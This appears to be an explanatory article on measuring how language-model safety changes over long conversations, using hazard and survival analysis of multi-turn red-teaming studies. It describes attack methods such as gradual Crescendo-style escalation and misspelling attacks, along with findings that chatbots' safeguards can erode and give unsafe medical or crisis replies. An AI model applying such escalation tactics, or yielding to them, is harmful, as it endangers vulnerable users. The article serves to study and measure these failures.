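# Does the safety of a language model decay exponentially with conversation length?

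## What does it mean for a model to become less safe as a conversation goes on?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one fragment at a time. Companies that build chatbots on these models train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon, and to handle others with care, for instance by pointing a suicidal user to a crisis line. A model is safe, in the narrow sense used here, when its replies follow those rules. Researchers have mostly tested safety with single prompts, judging the model's reply to one harmful request. But people have long conversations with chatbots, and a model that refuses at first may comply later in the same conversation. Researchers who study multi-turn safety examine how the chance of an unsafe reply depends on the number of turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply.

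Only the text of a conversation carries over from one turn to the next. Anthropic's interface to its Claude models is stateless by default, according to its documentation, so programmers must send the full history with every request. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic store the history on its own servers, but the model still works from all of it. To write its tenth reply, then, a model processes ten user messages and its own nine earlier replies.

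Earlier requests, refusals and concessions can therefore affect the model's later replies. Salmani and Lewis (2026) suggest in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that a concession in the history may encourage the model to keep conceding. They do not claim to have shown this, because in their experiments the number of turns, the user's requests and the model's own replies all increase together. The history can also make the model more likely to refuse. OpenAI's post *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to refuse a request that looks ordinary by itself when earlier messages contain signs of distress or harmful intent.

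In an earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), about people who turn to ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions" because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly name a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it may give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI did not report how often this happens, after how many turns, or whether the decline is steady or sudden.

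### Attacker, target and judge

Most of the available measurements come from red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Multi-turn red-teaming has three roles. The target is the model under test. The attacker, a person or another model, presses the target for something it should refuse and reacts to its replies. The judge, also a person or a model, labels each reply safe or unsafe. In Salmani and Lewis's experiments, the attacker is a second copy of the target with different instructions, so neither is more capable than the other, and the judge is Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta.

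The usual summary of such a test is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker obtained an unsafe reply within the allowed number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading, because the rate is the fraction of goals met, and each goal may have had one attempt or several hundred. They examine a published comparison in which one attack method scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The experimenters had drawn 392 replies per request for the higher-scoring method and judged the most promising one, but had drawn only one reply per request for the other. If a request has even a 1% chance of success per reply, 392 independent tries will succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

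*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) supports the same point with a test that involves no conversation. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests, in its original wording, 100 separate times to Llama 2, a small and now old open model. In the baseline of their main benchmark, which put the same requests to Llama 2, also without any attack, the judge had found no successes. Over 100 replies per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests. The model had not changed between replies; it had only had more chances to fail. The 50% figure depends heavily on the judge, a language model that scores the content of the answer. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced it with a search for stock refusal phrases, the figure rose to 100%. Some of the replies behind these figures were incoherent or off topic.

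A success rate that climbs with the number of turns is weak evidence that later turns are more dangerous than earlier ones, because it would climb even if every turn were equally dangerous.

### Who is talking, and why

People who worry about long conversations often have different conversations in mind, and length does different work in each.

Sometimes an attacker pursues one harmful objective for the whole conversation, making a new attempt at every turn. Salmani and Lewis study this case. They measure conversation length in single messages, which they call depth, and their longest conversations reach a depth of 101, or 51 turns. Risk can add up here because the attempts repeat, because the history grows, or both.

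When a user is distressed rather than trying to break the model, the danger is that their state worsens while the model goes along with it, perhaps without a single alarming message. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) simulates patients who begin with everyday stress and gradually move, over up to 20 turns, towards subjects where a chatbot is likely to overstep. It records the turn of the first breach. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses 16-turn conversations in which a schedule sets how distressed the simulated user is at each turn, with the risk of harm always confined to four turns. These designs are realistic, but they tie the turn number to the content of the messages. If the model does worse at turn 15 than at turn 3, the user's messages have also become more troubling, which could explain the difference.

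In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that its latest models kept "over 95% reliability" on a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to go wrong. In May 2026, it reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by a further 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It still called recognizing risk that emerges over time a difficult, long-term challenge. These results come from OpenAI's internal tests on deliberately hard cases, so they are weak evidence about ordinary traffic, as OpenAI itself warned about the error rates in its October post.

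A risky request can also come late in a long harmless conversation, such as a question the model should decline after forty messages about chemistry homework. Only one turn carries serious risk, so a longer conversation doesn't mean more attempts. If the model does worse on the late request than it would have done on the same request at the start, something about the history must be responsible. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tests a very short version of this, with one harmless question and its answer placed before the harmful request. A detector that reads the model's internal activity for signs that a refusal is due fired on 93.0% of the requests alone and on 89.5% with the preamble. This small drop doesn't show how the model's replies changed.

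### Four quantities

Even with the situation fixed, "less safe" can mean several things. Suppose ten conversations run for three turns each, and a judge labels every reply.

| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 2, 3, 4 | unsafe | safe | safe |
| 5, 6 | safe | unsafe | safe |
| 7 | safe | safe | unsafe |
| 8, 9, 10 | safe | safe | safe |

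The turn-level unsafe rate, u(t), is the share of all replies at turn t that are unsafe, whatever happened earlier in the conversation. At turn 2, the replies in conversations 1, 5 and 6 are unsafe, so u(2) is 3 out of 10.

The hazard, h(t), is the probability that the first unsafe reply comes at turn t, given that all earlier replies were safe. Four conversations fail at turn 1, leaving six. Of those six, conversations 5 and 6 fail at turn 2, so h(2) is 2 out of 6.

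Survival, S(t), is the probability that no reply through turn t is unsafe. Cumulative failure, F(t) = 1 − S(t), is the probability of at least one unsafe reply by turn t.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-level unsafe rate, u(t) | 4/10 = 40% | 3/10 = 30% | 2/10 = 20% |
| Hazard, h(t) | 4/10 = 40% | 2/6 = 33% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Survival, S(t) | 6/10 = 60% | 4/10 = 40% | 3/10 = 30% |
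| Cumulative failure, F(t) | 4/10 = 40% | 6/10 = 60% | 7/10 = 70% |

Conversation 2 fails at turn 1 and then recovers, and the three measures treat this differently. It counts as unsafe in u(t) at turn 1 and as safe afterwards. It counts in the hazard only at turn 1, because a conversation can have only one first failure. It remains a failure in F(t) at every later turn, which is reasonable if the unsafe reply contained something a user can act on.

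This model's turn-level rate of unsafe replies has fallen from 40% to 20%, and its hazard has fallen too. Cumulative failure, F(t), has still risen from 40% to 70%. It can't fall, because a conversation that contains an unsafe reply by turn 2 still contains it at turn 3. If the model became flawless from turn 4 on, F(t) would stay at 70%. If it kept improving at every turn but never became flawless, F(t) would keep rising slowly. This model therefore becomes less safe with length only when safety is measured over whole conversations rather than individual replies.

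Per-turn and cumulative failure rates also diverge in real data. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) put 500 scripted medical scenarios to eight models, for a total of 4,000 three-turn conversations. The simulated user describes a serious illness, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for medication advice, then tries twice more from a different angle. The share of unsafe replies was 26.4% at turn 1, 63.0% at turn 2 and 53.1% at turn 3. Replies became somewhat safer between turns 2 and 3, and 495 conversations with an unsafe reply at turn 2 had a safe one at turn 3. Cumulative failure still rose, from 26.4% to 66.0% to 71.6%.

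The hazard, calculated from the published counts, changed much more sharply, from 26.4% at turn 1 to 53.8% at turn 2 and 16.5% at turn 3. More than half the replies at turn 3 were unsafe, but only one in six of the conversations that had been safe until then failed at that turn. Nearly nine in ten of the unsafe replies at turn 3 came from conversations that had already failed. These figures pool models with very different failure rates, so the fall at turn 3 may not hold for any one model. The share of conversations with at least one failure ranges from 35.6% for Grok 4.3 to 97.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The automated judge also missed some failures. In 400 conversations that two physicians checked, the judge found failures in 66.0% and the physicians found them in 70.5%.

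Studies differ in which of the four they report, often without using these names. Salmani and Lewis continue the conversation after the first unsafe reply and report the share of safe replies at each depth, which is 1 minus u(t). Many attack studies stop as soon as the attacker succeeds, so nobody can recover a turn-level rate from their results. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) plots survival over ten-turn dialogues, with failure defined as the first turn at which a safety score drops below a threshold. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies hazard and survival to a different event, the first wrong answer under pressure. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) describes the hazard as the chance that the next strategy breaks an agent that has resisted all the previous ones, but it counts the attacker's strategies rather than turns.

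OpenAI did not specify in its October post whether "over 95% reliability" refers to replies or to whole conversations, and the difference can be large. If reliability were 95% per reply and failures were independent, only about 36% of twenty-turn conversations would have no failures.

To survive three turns, a conversation must survive each one, so S(3) is the product of three chances (in the toy example, 0.60 × 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.30). When the chance is the same at every turn, survival shrinks by the same fraction each time, which is exponential decay. A model that follows this pattern has not degraded in the sense of OpenAI's August statement, because its fiftieth reply is as risky as its first. Long conversations with it are more dangerous only because they contain more replies. If the conversation history weakens the safeguards, the hazard should rise and survival should fall faster than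 exponentially. If most failures come early and the remaining conversations are less prone to failure, the hazard should fall and survival should level off.

Let h(t), the hazard, be the probability that the next reply is unsafe, given that the conversation has stayed safe so far. If h(t) is roughly constant from turn to turn, survival, S(t), decays exponentially. Whether it is constant is an open question, and there is no obvious reason to expect hazards to have the same shape for every model and task. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) plots hazards for a task that tests consistency, not safety, in which a model has to keep waiting and fails when it gives in and eats. The hazard was low and nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini, spiked in the first few steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and had one peak early and another near the end for Llama 3.1 8B.

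## Why would safety decay exponentially, and what would follow?

If the hazard has the same value h at every turn, each turn multiplies survival by 1 − h. After t turns,

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

The exponential curve is a reasonable starting point because the model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation. If the user's attempts to get an unsafe response stay equally good and the history has no effect, the model has the same probability of failing on every turn.

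The half-life is the number of turns after which half of all conversations have failed. Setting (1 − h)^t equal to 1/2 and taking logarithms gives

t = ln 2 / −ln(1 − h)

or roughly 0.69/h when h is small. (The philosopher Toby Ord has applied the same idea to AI agents, whose success rate falls as tasks get longer.)

| Hazard per turn | Half-life | Survival at 10 turns | At 50 turns | At 100 turns |
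|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 turns | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 69 turns | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 13.5 turns | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% |

A hazard of 0.1% per turn is hard to notice in testing. A tester who sends a model 100 separate harmful requests, each with a 0.1% chance of getting an unsafe reply, will see no failures about nine times out of ten. But at the same hazard, nearly one in ten conversations of 100 turns will contain an unsafe reply.

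### A constant hazard means the model does not get worse

At a constant hazard of 1% per turn, a conversation with no unsafe reply in its first 49 turns still has a half-life of 69 turns, the same as a new one. Longer conversations are riskier only because they contain more turns, so a single 100-turn conversation has the same 63% chance of containing an unsafe reply as a batch of 100 one-turn conversations.

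Popular accounts usually describe a hazard that rises as the conversation goes on. Euronews (2025), in a report on a test by Cisco, said that AI systems "forget" their safety measures the longer a user speaks to them. Cisco held 499 conversations, each of five to ten interactions, with models from seven companies. But longer conversations would fail more often even if the hazard were constant. At 5% per turn, 23% of five-turn conversations would fail and 40% of ten-turn ones.

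### How to recognize an exponential

Taking the logarithm of the survival formula gives ln S(t) = t × ln(1 − h). A constant hazard therefore appears as a straight line on a plot of log survival against turns. A rising hazard bends the line downwards, and a falling hazard flattens it.

A quicker check needs only two numbers. Surviving 20 turns means surviving ten and then ten more at the same odds, so S(20) should be the square of S(10). In general,

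S(2t) = S(t)²

The doubling test checks whether safety decays exponentially. If it does, and 80% of conversations are still safe after ten turns, then 64% (80% of 80%) should still be safe after twenty. If the figure is higher, the second ten turns were less dangerous than the first ten for the conversations that were still safe when they reached them. If it is lower, they were more dangerous.

The medical conversations of Jamil and Schmitt fail this test. At turn 1, 73.6% were safe, so a constant hazard would leave 54.2% safe through turn 2. Only 34.0% were, a gap too large to be chance in 4,000 conversations. The simulated user's second message was much more effective than the first at eliciting an unsafe response.

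Over a short range, an exponential is hard to distinguish from a straight line. While h × t is small, the cumulative probability of failure is approximately h × t. At a hazard of 0.1% per turn, this approximation gives 5% after 50 turns, and the exact value is 4.9%. At 1% per turn, it gives 50%, but the exact value is 39.5%, so the curve is visibly bent.

*SAGE* (2025), a framework for safety evaluation, ran attacks with a limit of five, six or seven turns and found defect rates, its measure of failure, of 5.7%, 6.7% and 7.9% across all models. A constant hazard of 1.17% per turn predicts 5.7%, 6.8% and 7.9%. That is a very close fit, but a straight line fits just as well, and the separate model families don't follow the pattern. Between six and seven turns, the rate rose from 7.4% to 11.5% for the Phi-3 models and fell from 3.7% to 3.5% for the Llama-2 models. Cumulative failure can't fall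 as one set of conversations continues, so the three limits can't be successive points on a single curve. *SAGE* offers two explanations for the overall rise, only the first of which would mean that the model gets worse: models may become vulnerable because they retain the context, or longer attacks may offer "simply more opportunities to exploit".

A constant hazard, however small, also makes failure certain in the long run. At 5% per turn, 99% of conversations will have failed by turn 90. At 1% this takes 459 turns, and at 0.1% about 4,600, which is more turns than most people will ever have with a chatbot in one sitting.

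### Bounds that do not need a constant hazard

*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper and a lower bound on cumulative failure that hold even when the hazard changes from turn to turn. The paper develops a method for training models to resist multi-turn attacks.

The upper limit is the union bound:

F(t) ≤ u(1) + u(2) + … + u(t)

Every failed conversation contains at least one unsafe reply, so there can't be more failed conversations than unsafe replies, whether or not the failures are independent. In the previous section's example of ten conversations, there were nine unsafe replies over three turns and seven failed conversations. The bound was two too high because conversation 1 failed on all three turns, so the sum counts it three times.

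The bound becomes useless when the same conversations fail repeatedly. Jamil and Schmitt's turn-level rates add up to 142.5%, which is above the 100% limit for any probability, while the true figure was 71.6%.

The bound is much more useful for rare failures. If 0.1% of replies are unsafe at each of 50 turns, at most 5% of conversations can fail. The share could be as low as 0.1% if the same conversations failed at every turn, and it would be 4.9% if failures at different turns were independent. When failures are rare, assuming independence can therefore overstate the danger considerably but understate it only slightly.

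The lower limit requires a floor under the hazard. If h(t) is at least p at every turn, then

F(t) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^t

The probability that a conversation stays safe through turn t is a product of t factors, each at most 1 − p, so it is at most (1 − p)^t. Here p is a floor on the hazard, the chance of failure at each turn given no earlier failure. The hazard can vary between turns as long as it never falls below p. If p is 1%, at least 63% of conversations will have failed by turn 100.

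Li and colleagues use this to argue that small remaining risks become important with repeated exposure, but they assume the floor and do not estimate it. A model that picks its words partly at random gives almost any text some probability, so its hazard may never be exactly zero. But a floor of one in a billion per turn guarantees only about one failure in ten million conversations of 100 turns. The floor matters in practice only if it is fairly high and stays high.

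It won't stay there if the model never answers some of the requests. Imagine 100 requests, each with its own conversation. The model refuses 20 of them however often the user asks, and it has a 10% hazard on each of the other 80. Survival is then

S(t) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9^t

The hazard over all the conversations falls from 8% at turn 1 to 3.5% at turn 20. It is only 0.2% at turn 50, because by then nearly all the surviving conversations are about requests that the model will never answer. Cumulative failure levels off at 80%. Treating the first turn's 8% as a floor would imply that at least 98% of conversations fail by turn 50, when the true figure is just under 80%.

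Failure can also be less than certain if the hazard falls quickly, even if it never reaches zero. *Survival Strategies* (2008), which covers the general mathematics of long-term survival, gives a way to calculate this. If each period has 60% as much risk as the one before (measured by the logarithm of survival), the total risk over an infinite future equals that of 2.5 periods at the starting level. If the hazard were 5% at turn 1 and fell at this rate, about 88% of conversations would never fail.

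Conversations also end, so the claim that failure is certain in the long run applies at most to attackers who never give up.

### What the exponential assumes

Survival follows (1 − h)^t over a set of conversations if the hazard h is the same at every turn and in every conversation, and the attacker keeps trying to elicit an unsafe reply. The replies don't have to be fully independent, because survival is measured only up to the first unsafe reply, and the model's behavior after that doesn't affect the curve.

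Many attacks violate, by design, the assumption that every turn is equally risky. Crescendo, one of seven multi-turn attacks in Li and colleagues' tests, opens with harmless questions and escalates gradually. The model has far less opportunity to fail at turn 1 than at the turn where the attacker asks for the harmful content. The hazard should therefore rise over the conversation even if the model's resistance to any given message stays the same.

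The assumption that every conversation has the same hazard is just as doubtful, since some requests are much easier to get answered than others. Combining conversations with different hazards produces a curve that isn't exponential, even if the hazard within each conversation is constant. Pressure also varies with the user, and the hazard will fall when an attacker runs out of ideas, a drop that reflects the attacker's behavior more than the model's.

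If these assumptions held, one could measure h on single prompts and use it to calculate the safety of longer conversations. Li and colleagues prove that this can't work in general. They construct two hypothetical models that behave identically on every prompt in a finite training set. In a conversation whose opening message is longer than any of those prompts, one model gives an unsafe reply at every turn and the other never does. Since one can't distinguish the two models using data on single prompts, any prediction about long conversations requires an extra assumption.

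Real models are less extreme than this, but their first replies are also a poor guide to later safety. In Jamil and Schmitt's test, 24.4% of Grok 4.3's conversations that began with a safe reply later turned unsafe, compared with 96.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The models' safety ranking at the first turn did not fully predict how well they stayed safe afterwards.

An earlier version of the formula appears in an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He argued that if a language model gets each token (a fragment of text) wrong with probability e, an answer of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)^n. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives the example of a 1% error rate, at which only about 37% of 100-token answers would be correct. The argument assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun called a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive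 Errors are Independent?* (2025). *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) points out that the argument also requires errors to be unrecoverable.

Recovery doesn't lower cumulative failure, but another objection to exponential decay does apply to safety. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that the error rate varies across tokens, and that a few key tokens should be modeled with their own rate. Risk may likewise be concentrated in a few turns. Survival would then depend much more on the number of dangerous turns than on the conversation's total length.

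### Does anyone claim that safety itself decays exponentially?

Nobody seems to have published a claim that measured safety decays exponentially together with a proper test against other curves. The closest work is a theoretical result in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026). It gives a minimum probability that a model stays safe for k turns against any attacker who can change only a few characters of each message. If p is the model's worst-case probability of staying safe for one turn, its probability of staying safe for k turns is at least p^k. With p = 0.95, this guarantees 60% at 10 turns, 36% at 20 and 8% at 50.

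The guarantee decays exponentially, but the model may be much safer than the guarantee implies, because the calculation treats every turn as the worst possible one. Liu and colleagues then improve the guarantee by adding assumptions, for instance that a model well within safe territory will probably still be there after the next turn. This replaces p^k with β^k, which has a higher base, but the guarantee still decays exponentially.

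They also prove that p^k is sometimes the exact probability of staying safe, using an invented system without memory. Whatever the user writes, the system's next state is a fresh random draw that is safe with probability p. So nobody can guarantee a probability higher than p^k without assuming something about the system. The proof is not evidence that chatbots behave this way, and a chatbot that reprocesses the whole conversation for each reply is not memoryless.

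Liu and colleagues also measured safety on six models, with 100 trials for each combination of model, attack and conversation length. They report results at four lengths only for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023. One attack followed scripted templates that escalated in the style of Crescendo, and the other used small misspellings. The exponential rows below are calculated from the five-turn results.

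| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, share of trials with no unsafe reply | 5 turns | 10 turns | 15 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating attack, measured | 55% | 38% | 28% | 22% |
| Exponential through the 5-turn value | 55% | 30% | 17% | 9% |
| Misspelling attack, measured | 66% | 49% | 38% | 30% |
| Exponential through the 5-turn value | 66% | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Best guarantee | 36% | 13% | 5% | 2% |

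Measured safety fell more slowly than an exponential would, and far more slowly than the guarantee. Results for the other models mostly suggest slower-than-exponential decay too. If decay were exponential, survival at ten turns would equal the square of survival at five. Under the escalating attack, it was above the square for all six models, though only barely for GPT-4o (62% against 61%). Under the misspelling attack, it was above the square for four models and slightly below it for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

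But these numbers are weak evidence. With 100 trials, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, although Liu and colleagues state 5 or less. Chance could easily produce any of the gaps between five and ten turns. The gap at 20 turns under the escalating attack, 22% against 9%, is about 2.4 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance.

A bigger problem is that in escalating-attack trials longer than five turns, Liu and colleagues inserted harmless filler turns before the escalation. A 20-turn trial therefore seems to contain little or no more pressure than a five-turn trial, so the assumption of continued pressure fails. Survival still fell from 55% to 22%, though it should hardly have fallen if the filler carried no risk and had no effect on the model.

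The filler may have weakened the model's refusals, but the judge could also be responsible. It searched for keywords and labeled a reply unsafe if it contained a phrase such as "how to make" without a refusal, and a harmless answer can contain that phrase. When Liu and colleagues used a neural classifier instead, measured safety at five turns rose from 55% to 59% under the escalating attack and from 66% to 70% under the misspelling attack. A judge that wrongly flags a fixed share of harmless replies will produce exponential decay even if the model never does anything wrong.

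Salmani and Lewis also found a steep decline. In one case, the share of safe replies fell from nearly all to roughly 45% by depth 11, the sixth turn. But this is the rate of safe replies at each turn, not survival. It could fall because the hazard rises, meaning that conversations that are still safe become more likely to fail. It could also fall because conversations that have failed once tend to stay unsafe. If they never recovered, the share of safe replies would equal survival, and a constant hazard would make it decay exponentially.

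## How is the failure probability per turn measured?

Experimenters estimate the hazard by holding many conversations under the same conditions and recording the turn at which each one first fails. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) did this in *ADVERSA*, a pilot with only 15 conversations and three leading models of early 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The pilot is weak evidence about these models, but readers can redo its arithmetic by hand, and it had most of the problems that larger experiments face.

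### Running the conversations

The experimenter first fixes the requests, the attacker and the turn limit, because the failure probability per turn depends on all three. Owiredu-Ashley chose five harmful requests, tested each on all three models and allowed up to ten rounds. The attacker was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, fine-tuned on 10,724 adversarial examples. Ordinary models are unreliable attackers. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of the requests to write an attack.

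Even a specially trained attacker can weaken as the conversation grows. In early trial runs with a 30-turn limit, the attacker began to drop its objective after about 15 turns, and by turns 20 to 30 it was politely thanking the target for its views. A hazard measured that late would have been close to zero even if the target's safeguards were weak. Owiredu-Ashley therefore cut the limit to ten turns and instructed the attacker not to copy the target's tone. Any experiment with an automated attacker needs to check that the attacker is still pursuing its objective, because otherwise the target will seem to grow safer when the attacker has only weakened.

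The experimenter then defines an unsafe reply. In *ADVERSA*, three judges score each reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (a complete, usable answer), and a reply counts as unsafe when the median score is at least 4. A threshold of 3 would also have counted replies with general information that nobody could act on, so the hazard in round 1 would have been the same or higher. Each judge reads the request and the latest reply but not the rest of the conversation, so the length of the transcript can't directly affect the label. However, the judges could miss a harmful answer that an attacker collects in small pieces, none of which looks unsafe by itself.

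Measuring the failure probability requires several conversations per request, because each conversation is only one random draw. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) compares repeated sampling with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next fragment and so gives one fixed answer. For the stronger, more safety-trained models, most of the risk came from prompts on which the greedy answer was safe. If an unsafe reply has a 5% chance of appearing in each draw, one draw will miss it 95% of the time, but 20 independent draws will all miss it only 36% of the time. Repeated conversations also show whether failures are spread evenly across requests or come from a few easy ones. Owiredu-Ashley had only one conversation for each pairing of request and model, having dropped a planned experiment of 6,000 conversations because of the cost.

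The judge labels every reply, and the experimenter records the turn of the first unsafe one, or the last turn reached if there was none.

The experimenter must also decide whether to stop each conversation at the first failure. Owiredu-Ashley stopped, which takes fewer turns and is enough to measure the hazard, survival and cumulative failure. Continuing to the turn limit also gives the turn-level unsafe rate and shows whether the model recovers. It also helps when the judge makes mistakes, because if a false alarm ends a conversation, nobody can find out later at which turn the model would really have failed.

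### From counts to a survival curve

The estimated hazard at turn t is

ĥ(t) = d(t) / n(t)

Here d(t) is the number of conversations with their first unsafe reply at turn t, and n(t) is the number still at risk, meaning those that reached turn t with no earlier unsafe reply. Multiplying the chances of getting through each turn gives the Kaplan-Meier estimate of survival, the standard survival curve in medical research:

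Ŝ(t) = (1 − ĥ(1)) × (1 − ĥ(2)) × … × (1 − ĥ(t))

If every conversation either fails or runs to the turn limit, this product equals the share of conversations without a failure. The product becomes useful when some conversations end early for another reason, such as a lost connection or a user who leaves. Statisticians call these conversations censored, meaning that any failure would have come after the last turn observed.

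Suppose 10 of 100 conversations fail at turn 1. Of the remaining 90, 30 end before turn 2 without a failure, and 6 of the other 60 fail at turn 2. The hazard is 10% at both turns, so the Kaplan-Meier estimate of survival is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and cumulative failure is 19%. Counting the 30 as safe would give 16%, which assumes that none of them would have failed at turn 2. Leaving them out would give 16 out of 70, or 23%, because the 30 would no longer be counted among the conversations that got through turn 1.

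The estimate assumes that conversations that ended early were as likely to fail as those that went on. This is false if the attacker gives up mainly on the firmest refusals, because the conversations that continue are then the more vulnerable ones, and the estimated hazard at later turns is too high. *ADVERSA* had a rule that could have caused this problem, which was to end a conversation if the attacker refused to write a message in two consecutive rounds, but no conversation ended this way.

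To compare models or conditions, researchers can fit a regression to the hazard. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, in which the event is an agent giving up on a delayed reward, does this for 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps with eight models. The data have one row for each step at which a run was still going, marked 0 if the agent waited and 1 if it gave in. An agent that gives in at the third step contributes two zeros and a one. An agent that waits to the end contributes twenty zeros, which is how the method deals with censoring at the last step. The model is a logistic regression on these rows:

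ln[h_i(t) / (1 − h_i(t))] = α_t + X_i β

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that run i fails at step t. Each step has its own α_t, so the hazard can change in any way from step to step. A constant hazard is the special case in which all the α_t are equal. X_i lists the conditions of the run, including the model, and β gives the effect of each. A β of 0.7 doubles the odds at every step, which turns a hazard of 2% into 3.9% and one of 20% into 33%.

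In this form, a condition multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor at every turn. One model in this study tends to fail early and another late, and a single factor for each model averages over that difference. Estimating a separate α_t for each turn also requires failures at every turn. If no conversation fails at turn 7, the best-fitting α_7 is minus infinity, and the experimenter has to merge turns or assume a smoother curve.

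The study also reports restricted mean survival time, the area under the Kaplan-Meier curve up to a fixed limit. Its agents lasted 16.47 of the 20 steps on average. This number is easy to compare between models and doesn't require a constant hazard, but it can't show when the failures occurred.

### Working through the ADVERSA pilot

Four of the 15 conversations produced an unsafe reply, three in round 1 and one in round 2. The other 11 ran to round 10.

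| Round | Still at risk | First failures | Hazard | Survival | Failures expected at a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3 | 20% | 80% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 8.3% | 73.3% | 0.5 |
| 3 to 10 | 11 in each | 0 | 0% | 73.3% | 3.4 in total |

The last column comes from pooling all the rounds. The conversations lasted 3 × 1 + 2 + 11 × 10 = 115 rounds and had four failures, so a constant hazard would be 4/115, or about 3.5% per round. That predicts that 30% of conversations will fail by round 10, close to the 27% that did. But it predicts only half a failure in round 1, when there were three, and three or four failures from round 3 on, when there were none. A constant hazard therefore fits the final failure rate but not the timing of the failures, so the final success rate alone would give no reason to doubt the exponential curve.

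The early peak is at most weak evidence against a constant hazard. If the hazard were 3.5% in every round and the conversations were independent, three or more failures would occur in round 1 about 1.4% of the time. But one easy request accounts for two of the three early failures. Both Claude and Gemini wrote a fake academic abstract after the attacker presented it as research.

The percentages are also very uncertain. The Clopper-Pearson method, which calculates an exact confidence interval for a proportion, gives a 95% interval of 8% to 55% for the share of conversations that fail by round 10, and 4% to 48% for the hazard in round 1. Even these ranges assume that the 15 conversations are independent. Owiredu-Ashley warns against treating any result from the pilot as a stable property of any of the models.

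In three of the 115 rounds, all in conversations with Gemini, the attacker refused to write a message, so the target had nothing to answer. *ADVERSA* reports them as 3 of Gemini's 10 possible attack turns, but its averages imply that Gemini's conversations lasted 41 rounds in total, so the refusals affected about 7% of them. A conversation isn't at risk in such a round, so the analyst should leave the round out of n(t). Doing so raises the pooled hazard only from 3.5% to 3.6%, but if the attacker refused more often, counting these rounds would make the target look much safer than it is.

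Owiredu-Ashley also finds that in the conversations without a failure, the scores settled towards refusal by rounds 6 to 10, and suggests that the models may detect a persistent attacker and become more resistant. This is possible, but the scores would follow the same pattern if the attacker became less effective. The attacker was trained only on single-turn examples, and it had already strayed from its task in the longer trial runs.

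### Clustering, and what zero failures prove

Two conversations about the same request tend to end the same way, so they carry less information than two about different requests. If an experiment has m conversations per request, and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the total number of conversations is worth only

total / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 requests, ten conversations on each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 conversations are worth about 182.

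Turns within a conversation are also correlated. When the experimenter continues after a failure, the turn-level unsafe rates at turns 9, 10 and 11 come from the same conversations, so a sampling error that raises one usually raises its neighbors. The curve can therefore look smooth even when the estimates are imprecise.

The usual remedy is to resample whole requests. Jamil and Schmitt resampled their medical scenarios at random with replacement 5,000 times, keeping all three turns and all eight models' replies with each scenario. Each time, they recalculated every rate, including the number of conversations still at risk, and then they took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. This method, the cluster bootstrap, preserves the connections between turns and between models without anyone having to describe them. But it needs a fair number of requests, and the five in *ADVERSA*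 are too few.

Resampling also breaks down when no failures occur, because every resample then contains zero failures and the interval shrinks to 0%. If n independent trials produce no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure probability at about 3/n. This works because the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure probability, and this drops below 5% when n × p exceeds about 3, since e^−3 is roughly 0.05. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a study of when models should decline to answer, gives an example with no errors of one type in 41 trials. The exact upper limit was 7%, and the rule of three gives 3/41, or 7.3%.

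The 11 surviving *ADVERSA* conversations had no failures in their last eight rounds, a total of 88 rounds. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3.4% per round, just under the pooled hazard of 3.5%. But this assumes that the hazard was the same in all these rounds and conversations. Without that assumption, there are only 11 observations, each a conversation that did not fail in rounds 3 to 10, and the exact upper limit on the chance of failing in those rounds is 24%. If conversations about the same request always had the same outcome, there would be only five independent cases, and the limit would be 45%.

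Showing that the hazard is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent turns without a failure. Showing this for turn 50 alone takes about 3,000 conversations that reach that turn without an earlier failure.

### Guarantees for rare failures

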